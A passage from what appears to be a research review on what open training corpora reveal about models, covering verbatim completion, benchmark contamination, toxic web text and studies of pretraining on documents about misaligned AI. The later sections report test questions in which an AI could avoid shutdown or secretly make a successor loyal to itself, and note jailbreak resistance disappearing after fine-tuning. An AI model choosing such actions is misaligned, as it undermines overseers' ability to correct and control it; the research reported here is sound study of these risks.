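A model can produce a passage word for word even if the passage is absent from its training corpus. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers removed passages from the training data, trained a new model, and found that it could still complete some of them exactly. This happened even when the filter looked for overlaps as short as five tokens.

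One of these passages was a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Given George Washington's entry and the start of John Adams's, the model completed Adams's dates and continued with Jefferson and Madison. It could have learned the names and dates from other pages, and a numbered list can continue in few other ways. Another passage was a dictionary page for the fungus *Gyromitra infula*. The page repeats the name before "synonyms", "pronunciation" and "translation", so a model trained on pages with the same layout for other words only has to insert the new name.

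The passage wasn't in the training data, so this isn't memorization under the usual definition, but an outsider who can only question the model can't tell the difference. A publisher who gets a closed model to complete a paragraph can't be certain that the developer trained it on that paragraph, particularly if the text is formulaic. A long passage of distinctive prose would be much better evidence. For developers, deleting every exact copy of a text from the training data doesn't ensure that the model can't reproduce it.

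Most of what a model writes is not copied in long passages. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) measured what share of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in Pythia's output never occurs in its training data. This share rises with n, because any run that contains a new phrase is itself new. Compared with human writing, Pythia's text was more novel for runs of up to four tokens and less novel for longer runs. The model therefore repeats long phrases from its corpus more often than people writing independently happen to match them.

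Merrill and colleagues found that larger models produced less novel text, and that restricting a model to its more probable tokens also reduced novelty. The standard memorization test encourages copying by starting with a passage from the corpus and always taking the most probable token. Its results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what people see in ordinary use.

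## Can open data show when a benchmark score is inflated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. People use a model's score on it to predict how well the model will answer similar questions. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or answers. The model may then be repeating memorized answers, and its score may be a poor guide to how it will handle new questions.

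Suppose a share c of the questions is contaminated, and the model gets a fraction b of those right and a fraction a of the others. Its score is

(1 − c)a + cb = a + c(b − a),

so contamination has raised the score by c(b − a), provided that the two groups of questions are equally hard. If 30% of the questions are contaminated and the model does ten percentage points better on them, the score is three points too high. If the model does no better on them, the score is accurate despite the contamination. Anyone who has the corpus can estimate c by searching it, but b − a depends on what the model learned from the text.

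### One question, several verdicts

Even c depends on the definition of a match. One question in OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, begins "A red-tailed hawk is searching for prey" and continues "It is most likely to swoop down on". The options are an eagle, a cow, a gecko and a deer. Xu and colleagues found this question in the Pile, in a research paper that had turned it into a statement ending with the correct answer, "a gecko".

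*An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) describes some of the rules developers have used to decide whether a benchmark question is contaminated. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a question if any run of 13 words in it also occurred in the training data. For PaLM, Google flagged a question if at least 70% of its 8-grams (runs of eight words) occurred there. Li and colleagues join the question to its correct answer and look for a web page with nearly the same words in the same order.

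Xu's team cuts the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

η = (strings that occur in the corpus) / (all strings).

They call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

The table applies these rules to the hawk question, assuming the sentence in the research paper is the only match in the corpus. It treats "red-tailed" as one word and leaves out the letters before the options.

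| Rule | Text checked | Found in the corpus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text must occur | question and options | no | clean |
| Whole text must occur | question only | yes | contaminated |
| Any 13 words in a row | question only | yes | contaminated |
| 70% of 8-grams | question and options | 8 of 16 | clean |
| 70% of 8-grams | question only | 8 of 8 | contaminated |
| 50-character strings | question and options | 5 of 11 | suspicious |
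| 50-character strings | question only | 5 of 5 | dirty |
| Question joined to answer | question and "a gecko" | all of it | contaminated, with the answer |

Including the answer options changes the result under three of the rules, because the research paper did not copy the wrong answers. A small change in wording can also be enough for the 13-word rule to miss a copied question. If the paper had used "falcon" instead of "hawk", the longest shared run would have been 12 words and the rule would have marked the question as clean.

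Only the last rule takes the answer into account. A document that contains only the question gives the model no answer to memorize, although Li and colleagues warn that it may still give some advantage. A contamination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers used and which parts of the question they searched for.

### How much test material is in the corpora?

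Elazar and colleagues searched four large corpora (the Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR) for 82 test sets. They chose tests whose questions have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They counted a question as contaminated if all its parts occurred in the same document, in any order. They ignored the answers, because one copy of a test may give an answer as a word and another may give it as a number.

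For 67 of the 82 test sets, fewer than 5% of the questions were contaminated in every corpus. Some of the others had very high rates, in percent:

| Test set | Task | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | choose a likely cause or effect | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 100 |
| RTE | decide whether one statement follows from another | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 |
| WiC | decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 64.4 | 49.4 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
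| WSC273 | work out what a pronoun refers to | 29.3 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 58.2 |
| AESLC | write the subject line of an email | 1.6 | 0.3 | 45.5 | 0.1 |

A COPA score is much easier to trust from a model trained on C4 than from one trained on RedPajama, which contains every COPA question. But a high rate of overlap with the training data doesn't always mean that somebody published the test. AESLC consists of emails from the energy company Enron, and the Pile also includes Enron emails. Many of WiC's sentences are dictionary examples, so two of them can easily appear on the same dictionary page without any indication of the right answer.

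Xu's team later searched larger and newer corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks, sampling up to 1,000 from each. The table lists the percentage of dirty questions for some of these benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is a filtered web corpus with text up to 2022, and the last two columns give results for snapshots of Common Crawl.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Snapshot 2025-05 | Snapshot 2025-08 |
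|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The date of a corpus is sometimes enough to rule out contamination. The Pile and DCLM-baseline could not contain the 2024 AIME questions because both corpora are older than the competition. The date helps little with older tests. SQuAD's contamination rate rose from 2.7% to 33% between two Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, so someone who knew only that a model had trained on Common Crawl from 2025 could not have estimated the rate.

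For reading tests such as SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage the model has to read, not for the question about it. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in nearly every large corpus. A 40% rate for SQuAD therefore shows that many of the passages were in DCLM-baseline, but not that the questions or answers were.

The team also had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, examine the text around one match for each dirty question. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with their answers in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the correct answer. In the 2025-05 snapshot, these figures were 58% and 30.2%. GPT-4o mini was given only about 850 characters, so it would have missed an answer at the bottom of a long page.

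Most of the GSM8K matches came from a dataset that pairs the questions with deliberately wrong solutions, to test whether models can spot mistakes. A model that memorized those solutions could well do worse on GSM8K.

### Does overlap raise scores?

Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of more than 15 models on contaminated and clean questions. The models were open-weight, so the team used Common Crawl as a proxy for the training data and searched it with Bing.

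On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, models did up to 14% better on the contaminated questions, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, up to 7% better. On MMLU the difference was very small. Using the formula above, and treating these figures as percentage points, we can estimate how much the whole scores rose:

| Benchmark | Contaminated questions | Largest gain on them | Largest rise in the whole score |
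|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 45.8% | 14 points | 6.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 12.4% | 7 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 29.1% | very small | very small |

MMLU had more than twice HellaSwag's rate of contamination but showed less effect, so the amount of overlap predicted score inflation poorly. Larger models tended to gain more from contamination. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did 11 points better on contaminated ARC questions, while the 7-billion-parameter version did 6 points better. This fits the finding that larger models memorize more.

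The comparison has a serious weakness, because the contaminated questions may be easier, for instance if they are about well-known subjects. Li's team also didn't know whether any of the models had been trained on a given Common Crawl page.

Neither problem affects an experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers had the complete training data and could train the model with and without the test material. As *Olmo 3* (2025) explains, they concentrated on the mid-training data because two earlier studies, by Magar and Schwartz (2022) and by Bordt and others (2024), suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. They cleaned this data with a program called decon, which works in two steps:

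1. **Detection.** The program takes n-grams at regular intervals from each training document and checks whether they occur in any benchmark.
2. **Expansion.** Where it finds a match, it checks the n-grams on both sides and counts how many of them also match. If the count exceeds a threshold, it removes the document.

Checking only some n-grams at first saves time, and the second step keeps the program from discarding a document because of one common phrase. The team settled on the threshold as a compromise after reading many examples. Their first version missed contamination from SQuAD because of a processing error and also mishandled DROP, another reading test. They fixed this by comparing questions, answers and passages separately. Outsiders can find mistakes like these when the corpus is open, although openness doesn't prevent them.

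The team found some complete test or validation sets in the training data, often in collections such as Flan, whose makers had put benchmark questions into templates to teach models to follow instructions.

The developers then ran mid-training twice for 100 billion tokens, once with the original data and once with the cleaned data:

| Benchmark | Effect of removing the test material |
|---|---|
| DROP, SQuAD, Minerva (mathematics) | scores fell substantially |
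| SQuAD in an easier multiple-choice form | no real change, because scores were near the maximum either way |
| DeepSeek LeetCode (programming) | no real change, because scores were near zero either way |
| GSM8K | score rose |

GSM8K is the most surprising case because the whole benchmark had leaked into the original data. The developers of Marin, another fully open-data model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to the format, because the leaked questions were laid out differently from those in the test. This is plausible, since layout can greatly affect scores. In another experiment, the Olmo 3 team mid-trained a model on conversations with special markers around each turn. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because it kept producing the markers, mostly in ways that prevented the scoring program from finding its answers. However, there was only one run for each version of the data,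 so a small difference could also be due to chance.

Scores on DROP and SQuAD may have fallen because the model trained on the original data had memorized answers, or because it had more practice at that kind of question. The team removed both the test questions and the training questions that come with each benchmark, because it sometimes uses the training questions for testing too. For DROP, this meant removing more than 60,000 training examples. Practice might help on new questions of the same kind, so removing the examples could have lowered a score that was partly deserved.

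A researcher could separate these explanations by removing only the test questions and leaving the training questions in place. Alternatively, the researcher could insert text at random, as in *Hubble*, by adding a randomly chosen half of a set of new questions to the corpus and comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves. Neither difficulty nor practice could then explain a large difference.

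Contamination can also hide progress. The Olmo 3 team began cleaning its data partway through developing the mid-training mix. The average mathematics score rose from 48.7 with the third version of the mix, which still contained test questions, to 57.1 with the cleaned fifth version. The team thinks the real improvement was probably larger.

### Training with meaningless rewards

Another check starts with the model's behaviour. Some models with undisclosed training data improved on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, normally rewards a model for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so we might expect them to leave the model's scores unchanged.

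*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, argues that random rewards should raise scores only if the model has certain kinds of contamination. One possible mechanism is that training with these rewards makes a model more likely to give answers it already favours. If those include memorized answers to test questions, its score goes up.

Researchers can run this check on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, whose training data is public. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on examples of good answers. The check is a useful addition to decon because the developers concentrated their cleaning on mid-training and the later long-document stage, so test questions could remain in the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix.

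If training with random rewards leaves the scores flat, this is evidence that the model has no large store of memorized answers that such training can bring out. The corpus may still contain test questions, since the model may have seen them without memorizing them, or memorized them in a layout that the test doesn't use. The result applies only to the benchmarks and training method in the experiment.

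A rise would not prove contamination either. The textbook's argument seems too strong, because a model may also favour habits that help on any problem, such as writing out its working or putting the final answer where the scoring program reads it, and random rewards could strengthen those habits too. A researcher could check whether an open corpus contained the questions on which the model improved, but the cause would remain uncertain if the corpus were undisclosed.

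### Contamination that a search misses

None of the rules in the hawk example would be likely to find a web page that asked which animal a hungry hawk would probably dive at and gave a gecko as the answer. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple string matching misses paraphrases and translations.

Machine-generated training data can make test questions harder to find. Olmo 3's developers, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite a large set of mathematics problems and solutions for clarity. If a set like this contains a test question, rewriting can keep the problem and its answer but change the wording, so that a search for identical text misses it.

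Researchers can instead use a language model to look for similar meaning. However, according to *What Should We Remove?*, detectors that catch problems with changed numbers or renamed variables also flag many that are merely related to a test question, and removing all of these discards legitimate training data. It is also debatable whether a problem with new numbers should count as contamination. A model that has learned the method from it will do well on new problems too, so its score still predicts its performance well, whereas a model that has learned only the old answer will fail when the numbers change.

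Contamination can also enter during post-training. The Tülu 3 team searched candidate post-training datasets for 8-grams that also appear in benchmarks. They found questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, in the popular dataset NuminaMath, and questions from the programming test HumanEval in Evol-CodeAlpaca.

When a model's training data is secret, outsiders have to infer contamination from its behaviour. Fully open-data models let them check how well this works. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that makes a model answer without its usual step-by-step working, on the theory that a model that still succeeds may have memorized the answer. It applied the method to 700 MATH training questions with two assistants whose technical reports show that they had trained on those questions. Using accuracy as the measure, the method gave 99.2% confidence of contamination for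 Olmo 3 but only 87.9% for OLMo 2. Two measures based on the models' probabilities gave at least 99.5% for OLMo 2, so the confidence level depended on the measure even for a model known to have trained on the questions.

Contamination during reinforcement learning is harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) simulated it with mathematics and logic problems and found that existing detectors did little better than guessing. Its own method did better, but a developer could remove most of the doubt by publishing the list of training problems.

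### What developers report about overlap

Developers could also measure the overlap themselves and publish it with their scores. In Islam and Zaman's audit of 41 model releases, a developer earned a point for this only by reporting the overlap for every capability test whose results it published and explaining how it measured the overlap. None of the releases met the full requirement, including the 14 fully open ones.

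The Llama 3.1 report describes a method based on 8-grams and gives results for important benchmarks, but it gets no credit because it leaves out some tests. Olmo 3 gets none either, even though its developers published their cleaning program. Anyone can calculate Olmo 3's missing figures from its corpus, whereas only Meta can do this for Llama 3.1.

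## Does pretraining data predict harmful or unwanted behaviour?

Training makes a model continue text the way its corpus does, so we might expect a model trained on more insults to insult people more. Many developers filter out toxic pages for this reason. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used set of prompts that tend to draw toxic completions, calls analysis of the pretraining data "a crucial first step" towards understanding such output.

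The expectation that a worse pretraining corpus produces a worse-behaved model is roughly right for base models. It can be badly wrong for assistants, because the same post-training affects models differently depending on their pretraining corpora. In some experiments, the model with the worse corpus behaved better after post-training.

### How much toxic text do web corpora contain?

When Elazar's team audited ten corpora, the share of documents flagged as toxic depended heavily on the detector. Detection is difficult partly because a page can discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, as an article on suicide prevention does. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb into safe pages, pages that discuss a harmful subject, and toxic pages, which promote or contain the harm itself.

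| Corpus | Toxic pages | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | Pages that only discuss a harmful subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered version of Common Crawl, has almost the same share of toxic pages as the unfiltered crawl. It has much less sexual material, but a larger share of its pages encourage self-harm or extreme dieting.

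The percentages are uncertain. Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 491 pages that human experts had labelled. It found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. But the team had deliberately filled this test set with harmful and borderline pages. On the ordinary web nearly all pages are harmless, so one false alarm per hundred harmless pages would add about a percentage point to the estimated toxic share.

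The share of toxic text in a corpus also doesn't directly determine how often a model produces toxic output, because the output depends on the prompt. Mendu's team gave openings taken from web pages to six open-weight base models from Google, Meta and Mistral. About 10% of the resulting texts were toxic when the opening was safe, and 76% were when the opening was toxic. The second figure is somewhat inflated, since GPT-4o judged the opening and the completion together, and the team had chosen passages likely to lead to toxic text. Even so, predicting how often a model will produce toxic output requires knowing how people will use it as well as what is in its corpus.

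### A more toxic corpus and a less toxic model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmful pretraining data leads to harmful behaviour. They trained one-billion-parameter models of the OLMo design on mixtures of C4, which they treated as almost clean, and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps, up to 25% of the corpus. Each corpus had between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained two models on each.

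They gave the models 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and toxic text about minority groups. Perspective API, an automatic detector, scored the completions from 0 to 100 for toxicity. The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The main one, steering, changes a model's internal calculations while it writes:

1. Each layer of the model has 16 attention heads, units that carry information from one token to another. For each of the 384 heads, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless text by the head's output. The classifier gives a direction in which toxic text differs from harmless text.
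2. They picked 30 heads in which toxicity was easy to detect.
3. Whenever the model generated a token, they shifted the output of these heads away from the toxic direction, by a small, medium or large amount.

| Corpus | Correction | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
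| C4 only | medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model, as one would predict from the corpus. When both were steered, it was less toxic at any steering strength. Its advantage was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% of the corpus. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered C4 model.

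The last column shows how steering affected loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like choosing among 25 equally likely tokens instead of 14. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both tests than the C4 model with medium steering, and it also had a lower loss.

The result partly carries over to ordinary post-training. After training on pairs of answers with the better one marked, the C4 model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and the 4chan model scored 27.5. The gap was much smaller after training on examples of good answers, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. So predicting the size of the reversal also requires knowing the post-training method.

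Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the way models store concepts. A model represents a feature of a text, such as being toxic or being in French, as a direction in its vectors. It has to store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The team defines the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

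where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal writing. Pushing the model's vectors ten units away from toxicity then also pushes them eight units away from informality, and the model's writing suffers. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only three units, so the correction can be much stronger before it does the same damage.

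In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding data for these features reduced their entanglement to about the same level as the rest. This fits Merullo's finding that OLMo encodes a relation more simply when the relation's subjects and objects often occur together. On this account, a model that has seen little toxic text has no clean direction for toxicity, so it is hard to steer the model away from toxic output.

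The evidence from the OLMo models is less direct. Classifiers detected toxicity slightly better in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the C4 model, and more of its attention heads detected toxicity very accurately. But 4chan posts are also shorter, more informal and more conversational than C4 text. Showing that the toxicity itself caused the improvement would require a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of harmless forum chat. The models were also very small, and the best share of toxic text could be quite different for a large model.

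Li's team trained every model from the beginning. Repeating only the end of training takes less compute and can also isolate the effect of one property. The Pythia team did this in 2023, restarting from a late checkpoint and training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On a test that compares the probabilities of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, the retrained models showed less gender bias than the originals, most clearly at the larger sizes. Since the rest of the text was unchanged, the pronouns are the obvious cause. But the experiment doesn't show how to calculate a new model's bias from the number of pronouns in its corpus.

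### Documents about AI systems

Web corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that an assistant could learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and behave that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting on goals the developers did not intend.

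Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. There were four main versions:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it says about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without documents that matched a list of terms for AI or for hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team filled the gap by repeating others.
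- **Misaligned AI added:** the unfiltered text plus documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and does the wrong thing.
- **Aligned AI added:** the unfiltered text plus documents in which the AI does the right thing.

Language models wrote the added documents, which included news articles, research papers and stories. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

To score misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by letting it avoid being shut down. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the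 misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt with the options in both orders.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the added documents dealt with the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new situations. The team also trained versions in which the added documents appeared only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives misalignment rates in percent.

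| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
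| Aligned AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Aligned AI added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

The base models mostly fit the hypothesis. Filtering out text about AI lowered misalignment, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it much further, even on the textbook questions. Documents about misaligned AI, when spread throughout training, raised it by six points on the article questions but didn't change it on the textbook questions. They had a far greater effect when added late in training.

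A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows only a slight preference, on average, between the two actions. The filtered model's lower score of 31% is still evidence that ordinary text about AI affects which action a model chooses. The model that trained on misaligned examples at the end of its training scored 74%, which is much stronger evidence that a model can learn to prefer the bad option.

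All versions then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and a set of paired answers. This reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models to four points, or ten when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The models trained on aligned documents still did better than the unfiltered one, but by less. On the article questions, their lead fell from 36 points to 22 for the model trained on these documents throughout, and from 39 to 11 for the one trained on them only in mid-training. This was partly because their own rates rose. Tice and colleagues think the rates rose because the safety examples in post-training were about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, not about deception or seeking power.

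Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned examples throughout had a higher misalignment rate than the unfiltered model before post-training, but ended up eight to ten points below it afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with 4chan data, early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, the timing matters, because the models trained on these documents late remained worse than the unfiltered one. The team can't explain why the misalignment rate of the model trained on them throughout fell early in mid-training, when it was still training on misaligned examples at the same rate as before.

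The tests are simple, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model that picks the right option in a quiz may act differently when it is carrying out a long task. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Adding aligned documents also lowered average scores on capability tests by two to four points. Post-training can have an equally large effect, to judge by the Allen Institute's own 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant. It had a rate of 15% on the article questions without any of these documents, close to the 13% of the best unfiltered model with aligned examples. (Its pretraining was also much longer, so the comparison isn't exact.)

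### Does the effect survive later training?

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach a model good values by adding comments to its training documents. They took 500 billion tokens from the mix used to train Olmo 3 and used a classifier to find the harmful documents, which contained 5.5% of the tokens. Another language model then wrote comments on these documents and on an equal amount of harmless text. The comments were in the first person, as if an assistant were reading the document and judging it by a list of 35 principles. They averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

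The team trained one 3-billion-parameter model with these comments from the start, one with comments only in mid-training, one with both, and one with none. A fifth model had no comments and did not learn to predict the harmful documents. The team then post-trained all five on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers that matched the comments in principles and voice.

The researchers tested the finished assistants on moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. Adding comments only in mid-training gave no such benefit, and neither did leaving out the harmful text.

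This seems to contradict Tice's results, in which late documents worked well, possibly because Tice's documents described an AI in situations much like those in the test, while Minder's comments concerned all kinds of web pages. A model may need more training to generalise from comments on a recipe or a racist post to a decision about whether an AI should deceive its users. The two studies also used different tests and post-training data, so these experiments don't show which difference was responsible.

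The benefit on the dilemmas depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues repeated the post-training with the same prompts but with the original answers, which did not imitate the voice in the comments, and the model's risky choices did not decrease. They conclude that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character that the model learned in pretraining. Someone who examined only the corpus could therefore wrongly predict safer choices if the developer had used different conversations for post-training.

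Another test shows more directly that pretraining text can affect what the assistant says. For each of five principles, the team removed from the post-training data every conversation that cited it. A model that had trained on the comments still cited the missing principle about 21% as often as usual, on average. The model that hadn't trained on the comments never cited it, since it had no way of knowing that the principle existed.

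Small experiments would have underestimated this effect. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the model trained with comments made risky choices only about two points less often than the model trained without them, while the difference in the larger run was 18 points. With only two sizes, we can't tell whether the effect would keep growing. The larger models also trained on five times as much text, so model size may not explain the whole increase.

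Further training weakened the effect. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models made worse choices, although those trained with comments from the start still chose better than the others. Their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, mostly disappeared. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Adding a small number of safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

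In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training contradicts the earlier text. In their invented world, the model dispatches trading ships and can either follow a charter of seven rules or hire the cheapest crew. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both versions then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which was the reason for it.

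When the two motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents had determined how the models interpreted the examples. The team then repeated the experiment with the first model, but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

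The earlier training was stronger than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples were compatible with both motives and every example that could distinguish them favoured profit. Even so, 164 short examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The change was also hard to notice in conversation, because in chat tests the model still showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often as before.

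The model also had trouble applying rules it had only read about. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of these two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

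The effect also depended on the post-training method. With a version of Google's Gemma 4, the charter documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only eight points after reinforcement learning. When allowed to write out its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still hired the cheaper crew.

These results are compatible with Tice's. The conversations in Tice's post-training rarely dealt with situations like those in the test, so they did little to counter what the models had learned earlier. Baines and colleagues used examples aimed directly at the behaviour they were measuring. A tendency from pretraining may therefore partly survive a great deal of unrelated post-training and then be overridden by a few examples that contradict it.

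### What could someone forecast from the corpus alone?

These experiments are counterfactual retraining, or close to it, and are good evidence that changing the data changes behaviour. But they also suggest that the obvious rules for predicting a model's behaviour from a finished corpus are unreliable.

One way to predict behaviour from pretraining data is to count the documents on a topic, but this ignores when the model sees them. In Tice's experiment, about 5.5 billion tokens on misaligned AI, spread over the whole of training, raised the base model's misalignment rate by six points, while half a billion tokens at the end raised it by 29 points. A forecast based only on token counts would have ranked these two models in the wrong order. Access to the data in its training order would help, but forecasters would need further experiments to find out how much weight to give late text.

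It is also hard to tell which documents will affect a model's behaviour. Tice's team added fiction with kind and reliable AI characters to the training data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. These stories worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The researchers think the stories may contain too little about the AI's behaviour, or that small models can't apply lessons from such stories to questions about deception. Someone who predicted behaviour by searching the corpus for favourable portrayals of AI would have overestimated the effect of these stories.

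A proper test would use many corpora. Researchers could measure the same properties in each, fit a rule to the models trained on some of them, and then predict the behaviour of the models trained on the rest. This would be expensive. Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 GPU hours, which the team puts at roughly $35,000, and these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that researchers also have to repeat all of post-training before they can measure how a change to the corpus affects the assistant.

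Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut called grafting. They train the base model on the new documents, record how its parameters change, and add the same changes to the existing assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + (θ_base, retrained − θ_base),

where θ stands for a model's parameters. In their tests, the grafted models resembled models that had gone through the full process more closely than assistants trained directly on the documents did. But the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach was sometimes weaker. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it scored 42.5 out of 100 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training. Grafting could make it cheaper to try out many changes, though a forecaster would still be running models, not just reading the corpus.

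Unwanted behaviour is probably easiest to predict when it depends on technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and others filtered documents on dangerous technical subjects out of the pretraining data, and the models trained on the rest knew much less about those subjects. Kandpal's work on trivia would lead us to expect this. In that work, though, relevant text in the prompt made up for much of the missing knowledge. So if a corpus contains no instructions for making a weapon, we may be able to predict that the model won't know them by heart, but not what it could do with a search engine.

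## Does post-training data predict unwanted behaviour?

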